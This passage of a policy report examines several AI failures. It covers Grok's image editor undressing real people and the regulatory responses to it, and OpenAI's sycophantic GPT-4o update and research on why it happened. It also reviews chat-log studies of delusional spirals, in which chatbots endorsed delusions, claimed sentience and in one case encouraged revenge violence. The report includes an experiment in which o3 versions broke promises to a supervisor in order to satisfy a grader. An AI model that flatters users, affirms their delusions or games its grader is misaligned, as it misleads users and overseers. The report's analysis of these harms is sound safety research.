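On this evidence, xAI may not have intended Grok to undress strangers when it launched the editor, but by the end of the first week the company knew this was happening and was choosing to let it continue. The cases that Fontana and colleagues found after 14 January are harder to classify, but they look more like a failure of control because X had by then said that it would block such edits. A modest effort might have prevented them. Records of xAI's tests before the launch would help a court decide whether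 the company deliberately released the editor without safeguards. That claim would be much stronger if the records showed that staff had seen the editor undress real people in photos.

### The British and European investigations

Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did the same a day later. Britain and the European Union opened formal investigations, but neither had reached a decision by early December 2026.

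Ofcom opened its case on 12 January to establish whether X had done enough to protect people in the UK from illegal content. According to Digital Policy Alert, it announced an audit of X and Grok for February and March, using accounts and devices it managed itself. The audit covered some of the same weeks as Fontana and colleagues' data, so its results would be a useful check on theirs.

Ofcom narrowed its case in the 14 October update to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that unverified accounts could sometimes see pornography that X was supposed to keep from children, a problem not directly related to the Grok reports. X fixed the problem, and Ofcom set aside its assessment of the child-protection duties without making any findings. It is now focusing on illegal content, which includes non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material.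 If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke the law, it will issue a provisional notice and let X respond before it decides. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and it aims to publish another update before the end of the year.

Ofcom's powers depend heavily on Grok having published the pictures. As Ofcom (2026) explained in February, the Online Safety Act mainly covers material that users share with one another or find through a search. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service, even though X had left that version unrestricted. Britain's privacy regulator is separately investigating how xAI developed and deployed Grok. Since 6 February it has also been a crime in Britain to create such images or ask for them.

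The European Commission ordered X on 8 January to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, and on 26 January it opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act. This law requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X or closely enough connected to it that X should have assessed it. If the Commission disagrees, a platform could avoid the duty by leaving a risky chatbot out of its reports.

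### The EU ban on nudification

Nudification tools alter photos to make clothed people appear naked. An EU ban on them began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. It also covers AI-made child sexual abuse material. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026).

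The EU ban covers general-purpose systems such as Grok as well as dedicated apps. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026), providers may not put a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against making this material. This could change companies' incentives a good deal, because a regulator would no longer need to show that a picture had spread on a social network. The ban would also apply to Grok's app and website, which Ofcom's powers do not cover.

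But the ban covers fewer kinds of pictures than any of the three measurements. A picture of a real woman edited into swimwear would count as sexualised for CCDH, but probably wouldn't show "intimate parts" or "sexually explicit activities" under the EU's wording. In Fontana and colleagues' data, 42.2% of the confirmed conversations included a request to remove clothing or increase nudity. The ban may not cover many of the other conversations, depending on how regulators and courts interpret it.

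Enforcement will be harder against small operators than against X. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found that about one in six of the women appeared in deepfake pornography or had their names associated with it. Most of this material is on small sites, often outside the EU. In the brief, published before the ban applied, they also criticised EU law for setting no fixed deadline for platforms to remove such images, while the United States and Britain require removal within 48 hours. But a new US regulation did not suppress activity on three forums where people make these images, according to a study cited by Fontana and colleagues.

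## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. People who tried the update before release liked it. But the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

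OpenAI chose the training reward that probably caused the sycophancy, and it released the update despite doubts from some of its testers. It didn't intend the model to flatter users, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

### A new reward for pleasing users

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals at once. Some measure whether an answer is correct or safe, others whether users like it, and the weight OpenAI gives each one shapes the resulting model. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of the user and trained it on more recent data.

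Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI hasn't published the weights, but an invented example shows how such a change can tip a model into flattery. A user might plan to put all her savings into a restaurant and ask ChatGPT about the plan. A flattering answer would call it inspired, while a candid one would point out that she has no money set aside for a slow first year.

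| Answer | Primary reward, $P$ | User approval, $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 |

If $w$ is the share of the total weight that goes to user approval, the combined reward is

$$R = (1-w)P + wU$$

With $w = 0.2$, the candid answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. With $w = 0.5$, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60. The two answers tie when

$$0.8 - 0.4w = 0.5 + 0.4w, \quad \text{so} \quad w = 0.375$$

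Above that weight, training favours flattery, although the penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how far it goes.

How much weight user approval needs before flattery scores higher depends on the question. Suppose the flattering answer always gains 0.5 in approval. On a maths problem where agreeing with the user means giving a wrong answer, it might lose 0.9 in primary reward, and approval would need about 64% of the weight for flattery to win. On a question about whether to apologise to a sister, the flattering answer might lose only 0.1, and about 17% would be enough. A company that set the weight at 30% would get a model that still corrected users' algebra but told them they didn't need to apologise.

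The restaurant example also shows how two changes that are harmless alone can do harm together. If each moved 20% of the weight towards signals that favour agreement, neither would reverse the order by itself, but the two together would. The real changes probably did not combine this simply. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect.

### Why OpenAI released it

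The results of OpenAI's offline tests, which it runs before any user sees a model, generally looked good. The tests covered maths, coding, personality and general usefulness, but none of those OpenAI used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users.

OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users on the old one. Users with the new model seemed to like it. This was weak evidence that the update was good for them, because OpenAI measures such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn more thumbs-up. A model can do that by being more useful or more flattering, and the test couldn't distinguish between the two.

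Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the hands-on testing didn't explicitly cover it, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI released the update because its metrics were good, despite the testers' vague unease, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

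The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B test results looked good. It also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. These changes are sensible, but they depend on OpenAI being willing to overrule its users' stated preferences.

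### Do people really prefer flattery?

Researchers had described the problem well before the update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. In one test, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when the user replied to its answer, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In another, accuracy fell by up to 27% when the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

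To find out why, the researchers examined 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic. Agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred, though no single feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about 6%. People also tended to prefer more truthful replies. The reward model for Claude 2 scored a well-written flattering reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction that explained the user's mistake above the flattering reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the flattering reply higher 45% of the time.

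Sharma and colleagues found that using such scores had mixed effects on sycophancy. Some kinds grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but using the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies reduced two kinds. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

A later Meta study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), further qualifies the explanation. It distinguished agreement with valid claims from agreement with claims that a good reply should have challenged. In three collections of human comparisons, people preferred the more agreeable reply only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and often when agreement was appropriate.

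The results varied a lot with who was judging. Chatbot Arena is an open website where members of the public compare replies and vote for the better one. When a user there made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, voters preferred the more agreeable reply 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries preferred the less agreeable reply 2.3 points more often. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from people reacting to replies in their own conversations, so the Chatbot Arena result is probably the better guide to the April update.

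Replacing human raters with AI doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write grading instructions for 20 values that they expected to encourage agreement. Its instructions for "social harmony" rewarded avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on the 20 sets of instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% when trained on instructions for the opposite values.

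Memory made a larger difference. When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. These results support OpenAI's suspicion that memory can make sycophancy worse. The profiles described invented people, however, so the figures don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

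Agreeing with users might be a good strategy for a chatbot even if nobody enjoyed flattery. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Çelebi and colleagues, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which users check surprising answers more often than expected ones. A chatbot meant to avoid being caught in an error then does best by staying close to what the user already believes.

### The effect on users

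*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports that 11 models, including GPT-4o, affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. The researchers chose only posts where the forum had ruled against the writer, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

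They also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more candid one. After eight exchanges, those with the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The researchers measured intentions straight after the chat, so the effect on what people later did may be smaller.

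In all three experiments, people rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted them more and were more inclined to return for advice. This is the best evidence that a change can make a chatbot worse and still score better in an A/B test. In one experiment, the researchers also varied whether replies sounded warm or machine-like, which had no significant effect on how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. So making a flattering chatbot sound less friendly probably won't fix the problem.

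### Models that side with the grader

Better rewards may not be enough if a model learns to pursue whatever its grader scores highly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) looked for this behavior in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model pursuing reward behaves the same as one following the developers' wishes, so the researchers had to create cases where the two conflicted.

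They did this by training two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described an automated grader that rewarded finishing a task by any means, and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only with a certain editing tool, and had it promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

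| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. On average, later versions also more often followed the grader's preference over the user's on coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, although the trend was weak or mixed on some tasks. These results come from unfinished models doing mostly coding work, and the o3 that OpenAI released may have behaved differently.

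The experiment didn't measure flattery, and its grades conflicted with users' preferences. In the April update, users' approval was part of the grade, so a model trying to raise its grade would have flattered them. Højmark and colleagues' result is more worrying for OpenAI's repair, because a model that looks for what a grader rewards could be candid whenever it recognised a test for sycophancy and go back to flattering people in ordinary conversations.

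### Can flattery mislead a rational user?

Most flattery does limited damage, but some users have developed delusional beliefs over long conversations. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how this could happen to someone who reasons well. The simulated user follows Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a belief.

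The user starts by giving a false claim a 50% chance of being true. In each round she states an opinion, and if she is 70% sure of the claim, she voices it 70% of the time. The chatbot then reports one piece of evidence. An impartial chatbot picks a true fact at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she just voiced, even if it has to make something up. The user assumes every report is impartial.

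Evidence in this world is weak. A random fact supports the claim 60% of the time if the claim is true, and 40% of the time if it is false. Suppose the user voices the claim and the chatbot replies with a report that supports it. Her new belief is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.6$$

One flattering reply has moved her from 50% to 60%. She will now voice the claim more often, which gives the chatbot more chances to confirm it. If $b$ is her current belief in the claim and $\pi$ is the share of replies in which the chatbot flatters her, the chance that the next report supports the claim is

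$$q = \pi b + 0.4(1-\pi)$$

An impartial chatbot ($\pi = 0$) supports the false claim 40% of the time whatever she believes, so its reports tend to bring her back to the truth. If the chatbot flatters her in half its replies, the chance $q$ that a report supports the false claim rises above 50% once she is more than 60% sure of it, and her confidence in it then tends to grow. She becomes 99% sure once she has heard 12 more reports for the claim than against it.

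Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of flattery. Half the simulated users became at least 99% sure of the false claim when the chatbot always flattered them. Even a chatbot that flattered in one reply out of ten misled significantly more users than an impartial one.

The researchers then tried two remedies. They restricted the chatbot to true facts, which helped but didn't solve the problem, because it could still choose which facts to mention. With two facts to choose from in each round, it can find at least one that supports the false claim 64% of the time. They also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may flatter her and tries to estimate how often it does. She was misled much less often, and heavy flattery misled her least because it is easy to spot. Moderate flattery still raised the risk.

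The title's claim about "ideal Bayesians" is a bit too strong for the first user, who reasons perfectly from her evidence but is badly mistaken about where it comes from. The user who knows about flattery is a fairer test, and her risk is small. If she starts at 50% and correctly understands how the chatbot chooses its evidence, Bayes' rule implies that she will become 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about one in 99 conversations, averaged over the rates of flattery she considers possible. Chandra and colleagues reply that even a small risk matters when a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users.

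The starting belief of 50% is also unrealistic for more outlandish delusions. A user who initially gave a claim a one-in-a-thousand chance of being true would need 29 more reports for it than against it to become 99% sure. She would also nearly always state the truth, which a flattering chatbot would then confirm. The model therefore explains how a suspicion becomes a firm belief better than it explains where an outlandish idea comes from.

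The simulated user also hears only from the chatbot. In a related mathematical model, *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), genuine outside information can dislodge an entrenched false belief. A friend or a doctor might do the same.

Another simplification in Chandra and colleagues' model probably makes chatbots look safer than they are. The simulated chatbot responds only to the user's latest opinion, but *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that a real chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies did more than anything else to sustain delusional content. Chandra and colleagues didn't fit the model to real conversations, although flattery is common in the chat logs examined in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026).

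### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI rolled back the April update but kept GPT-4o, which was still known for a people-pleasing style, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested, and within days chief executive Sam Altman said paying subscribers could have GPT-4o back.

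OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said it had restored the model because some subscribers wanted more time to move their work to a new one and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, put this at about 100,000 people. The percentage understates the model's appeal, because most people use ChatGPT for free and couldn't choose it.

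Even so, the protests were intense. Viewers sent thousands of messages about GPT-4o during a live podcast with Altman, and some users built their own versions through OpenAI's service for outside developers, where the model was still available. One user wrote that other models could say "I love you" but only GPT-4o "made me feel it". Users also disliked GPT-5.2's extra guardrails, which discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with GPT-4o.

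OpenAI retired GPT-4o anyway, but the company had used the feedback to shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and it let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT sounded. Making a chatbot warmer carries some risk. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite a 2026 *Nature* study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

The April update was mainly a failure of control, but OpenAI chose to bring GPT-4o back after publicly explaining the dangers of flattery. It restored the model only for paying customers, which suggests that money was part of the reason. OpenAI also had decent reasons to listen to the users who wanted it back. A clinical psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot could help socially isolated people practise their social skills, and that losing one could feel like losing a friend.

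OpenAI eventually retired the model against the wishes of its most devoted users, so commercial pressure wasn't decisive, but by then the decision disappointed very few people. The problem is harder when a chatbot flatters enough that most customers prefer it but too little for them to complain. The April update flattered users too much, and their complaints helped to end it within days, but a milder version might have passed the same tests and stayed in use.

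## Long conversations in which users became delusional

A few people have talked to a flattering chatbot for months and come to believe that it was alive, or that together they had made historic discoveries. Researchers call these long exchanges, in which user and chatbot strengthen each other's expressions of a false belief, delusional spirals. The press often calls them "AI psychosis", but this is not a diagnosis, and psychosis usually involves symptoms besides delusions, such as hallucinations and disorganised speech.

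The most detailed evidence comes from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, for which Jared Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people who reported psychological harm. Most of the chatbot messages came from OpenAI's models. When ChatGPT told a user that a delusion was true, it did something OpenAI had meant to prevent. In October 2025, OpenAI changed its Model Spec to say that models should avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress, and described the change as making a longstanding goal more explicit.

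### Whose conversations the researchers studied

Moore and colleagues collected some of the chat logs through a survey, run from September 2025 to January 2026, that asked for volunteers to help study whether chatbots could unintentionally cause harm. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit community for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Journalists also referred people whose stories they had already investigated, and their reporting matched the events in the logs. The researchers left out eight logs that were not in English, along with any that were hard to process or showed no sign of delusions.

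The remaining 19 logs vary widely in size. One person and their chatbot exchanged 121,415 messages over 583 days, an average of more than 200 a day. That log makes up 31% of the collection. The two heaviest users account for almost half of the collection, while five people submitted a single conversation each. To stop the heaviest users from dominating the results, the researchers usually calculated a percentage for each person and averaged the 19 percentages. Where the logs identified the model, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o.

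### From ordinary requests to delusions

Several of the conversations began with mundane requests. One person asked for career advice, came to rely on the chatbot to discuss spiritual and romantic matters, and then started planning a wedding with one of the characters it played. Another, who was writing a screenplay, asked the chatbot to play a recurring character and fell in love after it wrote love letters. Eugene Torres, an accountant whose case Chandra and colleagues describe, first used a chatbot for everyday office tasks.

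In one log, the false idea seems to have come from the chatbot. It gave a user a wrong explanation of physics, and the user concluded that they had invented a way to see into the future. When the user decided to notify space agencies, the chatbot flattered the user for it.

Another user, while discussing whether the chatbot was sentient, brought in articles and accounts from people they knew as evidence that it was not. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something that others "have worked very hard to suppress". Outside information can pull someone out of a delusion, but it helps much less if the person asks the chatbot to assess it.

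One of the 19 people died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. This user had fallen in love with the chatbot and believed that AI was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide and that the user had to kill its employees. In what appears to be the same log, the user threatened to kill people at an AI company that he thought had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first, and said that if he still wanted revenge afterwards, he should take it with her beside him.

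CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* opens with a less severe case. Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer in Los Angeles, went to a beach one evening in April 2025 for a date with a fellow writer called Aven, who never came. Small's belief that Aven would come could be proved wrong at a fixed time and place, unlike a belief about a cosmic mission or a suppressed discovery.

### How reliable are the labels?

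Moore and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to label nearly 400,000 messages because there were too many to label by hand. They first read samples of the logs, drew up 53 possible labels and cut them to 28 over several rounds of testing. The labels cover behavior by both users and chatbots, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. Gemini scored how well each label fitted each message from 0 to 10, using the three previous messages as context. Most labels required a score of at least 7, but some, including those for self-harm and violence, required at least 9.

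To check the results, the researchers took ten messages that Gemini had flagged for each label and ten chosen at random, 560 in all. Three of them rated each message without seeing Gemini's answer. Gemini agreed with the human majority on 77.9% of the messages, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.779 - 0.489}{1 - 0.489} \approx 0.57$$

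Here $p_o$ is the share of messages on which Gemini and the human majority agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each applied a label. A score of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The human raters scored only 0.61 among themselves on a similar measure, so the task itself accounts for much of the difficulty.

Gemini's errors were mostly false positives. It flagged 299 of the 560 messages, of which the human majority confirmed 183, and it missed only eight that the humans flagged. Among the 280 messages chosen at random, Gemini applied the label being checked 49 times and the humans 25 times. Many of the study's percentages are therefore probably too high, although the problem is much worse for some labels. The table shows the frequency of several chatbot behaviours alongside the results of the human check.

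| What the chatbot did | Average share of its messages | Gemini's labels that humans confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Praised or encouraged the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Claimed abilities it lacked | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Endorsed a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Expressed romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
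| Encouraged or helped with violence | 0.1% | 3 of 10 |
| Encouraged or helped with self-harm | Under 0.1% | 3 of 10 |

The finding about sentience is the most reliable. Chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in about a fifth of their messages, and did so in every log but one. Humans who checked Gemini's labels for these claims nearly always agreed with them. The 37.5% figure for grand significance is much less reliable, because humans confirmed only 4 of the 13 labels they checked. If that rate held across the whole collection, the true share would be about 12%, though 13 messages are too few for a firm correction.

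The overall figure for sycophancy may also overstate how much the chatbots flattered users. Moore and colleagues report signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages (the paper's introduction gives more than 80%), but they counted summaries of what the user had just said, which good therapists give all the time, and praise, which can be deserved.

### Replies to suicidal and violent thoughts

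Two researchers read every user message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, because these messages were sensitive. They confirmed 69 suicidal messages and 82 violent ones, then looked at what the chatbot wrote within the next three messages.

After a suicidal message, the chatbot acknowledged the user's painful feelings 66.2% of the time and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time (about seven cases). After a violent message, it discouraged violence only 16.7% of the time and encouraged it 33.3% of the time. One passage in the paper gives the rate of encouraging violence as 17%, but this appears to be a mistake, since it matches the figure for discouragement.

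These percentages describe a handful of people. Only two participants sent five or more messages with violent thoughts, and only three sent that many with suicidal thoughts. The figures for the chatbot's replies also rely on Gemini's unchecked labels. When humans reviewed ten messages that Gemini had labeled as encouraging violence, they confirmed only three. The true number of encouraging replies could therefore be well below the roughly 27 implied by the headline figure. Still, the reply about taking revenge with a resurrected girlfriend clearly encourages violence, and a company would want to know about even one like it.

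The contrast between suicide and violence is plausible despite the small numbers. Developers have trained chatbots for years to recognise a suicidal user and offer a helpline. A user who threatens revenge on behalf of a fictional character is a much stranger case, and the model probably responds to it more as it would to a story.

### Romance, sentience and longer conversations

Every participant expressed friendship or romantic interest towards the chatbot, and 15 of the 19 expressed romantic interest at least five times. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

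Moore and colleagues also tested whether such messages came before longer conversations. For each label, they fitted this equation:

$$\log L_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C_t + \beta_2 F_t + \varepsilon_t$$

$L_t$ is the number of messages left in the conversation after message $t$. $C_t$ is 1 if the message has the label and 0 if it doesn't, $F_t$ is the fraction of the conversation already completed, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the variation the equation doesn't explain. The important number is $\beta_1$. If it is 0.7, for example, a message with the label has about twice as many messages after it ($e^{0.7} \approx 2$) as one without it at the same relative point in the conversation.

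For romantic interest, from either side, the remaining conversation was more than twice as long. Chatbot claims of sentience also predicted substantially longer conversations.

Romance may keep people talking, but its association with longer conversations could also come from how people organize their chats. The median conversation in the collection had 14 messages, while the longest had 5,067. Someone who keeps one ongoing thread for a romantic companion and opens a new one for each recipe or work email would produce the same association, even if the chatbot's affection had no effect on how long they stayed. A better test would compare the same person's romantic conversations on days when the chatbot returned their affection with those on days when it declined.

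OpenAI has more choice over romantic role-play than over the delusions, since it bans such role-play only with users it believes are minors. Moore and colleagues argue that general-purpose chatbots should not claim sentience or express romantic or even platonic interest in users. They acknowledge that fiction can be a safe use, but one of their participants began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe the chatbot was a sentient version of a character.

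Users can also carry a persona from one conversation to the next. One participant asked the chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite the safeguards. The user pasted the chatbot's message into many new conversations and kept refining it. A new chat normally removes the earlier messages from the model's context, but this user put the most important part back each time.

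### What these logs cannot show

Moore and colleagues chose logs that contained delusions from people who said a chatbot had harmed them, so their percentages can't be used to estimate how often chatbots harm people. The study also has no ordinary users for comparison, so it can't show whether the behaviours it counted are unusual. If chatbots praised the user in 65% of messages in delusional conversations and 60% of messages to programmers and students, praise would barely distinguish the two groups. There would be much more reason to suspect that praise contributes to delusions if the figure for ordinary users were 20%.

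GPT-4o's predominance in these logs is weak evidence that it was more dangerous than its rivals, because it was ChatGPT's main model for much of the period and would probably dominate almost any collection of ChatGPT logs. The researchers say they don't have enough data to compare it with GPT-5.

A useful next step would be to apply the 28 labels to chats from equally heavy users who had no delusions, which OpenAI could do fairly easily with its own data. *DelusionEval* (2026) also uses the logs, turning transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals into a test for newer chatbots.

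### How many people might be affected?

Chandra and colleagues report that the Human Line Project had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals. This count includes only people who found one small organisation, so the true total is surely higher. Company figures are much larger but measure something different.

The figure of 560,000 ChatGPT users a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania assumes 800 million weekly users, a total that Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* attributes to OpenAI's chief executive. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share may be unusually attached to ChatGPT emotionally. Each share equals 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

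In any group of 800 million people, some will be psychotic, manic or suicidal in a given week, whether or not they use a chatbot. To show that ChatGPT raises that number, OpenAI would have to compare people who use it with similar people who don't.

Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used Claude models to classify 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. The study measured "reality distortion potential", meaning that a conversation could leave the user with false beliefs. The severe level covers replies that confirm a delusion, such as the belief that the government is plotting against the user, and replies that supply fabricated information. It appeared in 0.076% of conversations, about one in 1,300.

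In one group of severe conversations, Claude treated everyday coincidences as proof that users were being watched or stalked, and told them so with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another, it agreed that users were prophets or gods. Across the moderate and severe conversations, the most common problem was that Claude agreed with what the user already believed. It rarely invented claims outright. Most of these conversations got worse as they went on.

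The researchers also found signs in 0.048% of conversations that a user had adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. Some of these users had sent confrontational messages, ended relationships or prepared public announcements, and most still held the belief when the conversation ended. The true rate is probably higher, because users who act on a false belief often won't come back and mention it.

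| Measure | Share | Applied to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania (OpenAI) | 0.07% of weekly users | 800 million users | 560,000 people a week |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent (OpenAI) | 0.15% of weekly users | 800 million users | 1.2 million people a week |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment (OpenAI) | 0.15% of weekly users | 800 million users | 1.2 million people a week |
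| Severe reality distortion potential (Sharma and colleagues) | 0.076% of conversations | 100 million conversations a day | 76,000 conversations a day |
| Signs that a distorted belief took hold (Sharma and colleagues) | 0.048% of conversations | 100 million conversations a day | 48,000 conversations a day |

The 100 million conversations are an assumption about a large chatbot, not Anthropic's actual traffic. OpenAI's 0.07% and Anthropic's 0.076% are similar by coincidence. OpenAI counted people who might be ill, while Anthropic counted conversations in which the chatbot might have misled someone, and most of those users may have been well. The possible distortions were most often about what another person was thinking, and a user whom Claude wrongly convinces that his boss hates him has a false belief but isn't delusional.

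The Anthropic figures also depend on an AI's judgement. Claude Opus 4.5's ratings were within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time on a four-level scale, but it could have achieved that while often confusing moderate cases with severe ones. Even if only a tenth of the severe cases involved real delusions, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 7,600 such cases daily.

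Users don't seem to mind, since conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort reality got more thumbs-up ratings than average. The same tension between approval and accuracy lay behind the April update. In user-submitted feedback, potentially disempowering conversations, a broader category that includes handing moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot, also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was because the models, the users or the kind of person who sends feedback had changed.

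### How much did OpenAI's repair achieve?

OpenAI says its October 2025 update to GPT-5 cut unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in real use. The company reports the same reduction for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and a reduction of about 80% for emotional reliance. On its deliberately hard tests, the share of acceptable replies rose from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance.

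These are large improvements, but for real use OpenAI published only the relative change, not the rate before or after the update. About 0.01% of ChatGPT messages contain possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 250,000 a day out of 2.5 billion. If a fifth of the replies to these messages were unsatisfactory before the update, a 65% cut would reduce the unsatisfactory replies from 50,000 a day to 17,500. If only one in a hundred were, the same cut would reduce them from 2,500 to 875. OpenAI must have some estimate of the actual rate, since it calculated the reduction, and outsiders would learn far more from that rate than from the percentage.

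OpenAI also measured the 65% figure against the August 2025 version of GPT-5 rather than against GPT-4o, the model most relevant to the 19 logs. When clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o on hard cases, they found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies, depending on the subject, so the new model still gave about half as many as GPT-4o.

OpenAI says its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a set of long, difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. This is encouraging because long conversations had been a known weakness. But the result may not carry over to delusions, because a user who asks for dangerous instructions is easier to recognise than one who spends three months developing a theory of consciousness.

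### Do chatbots cause psychosis?

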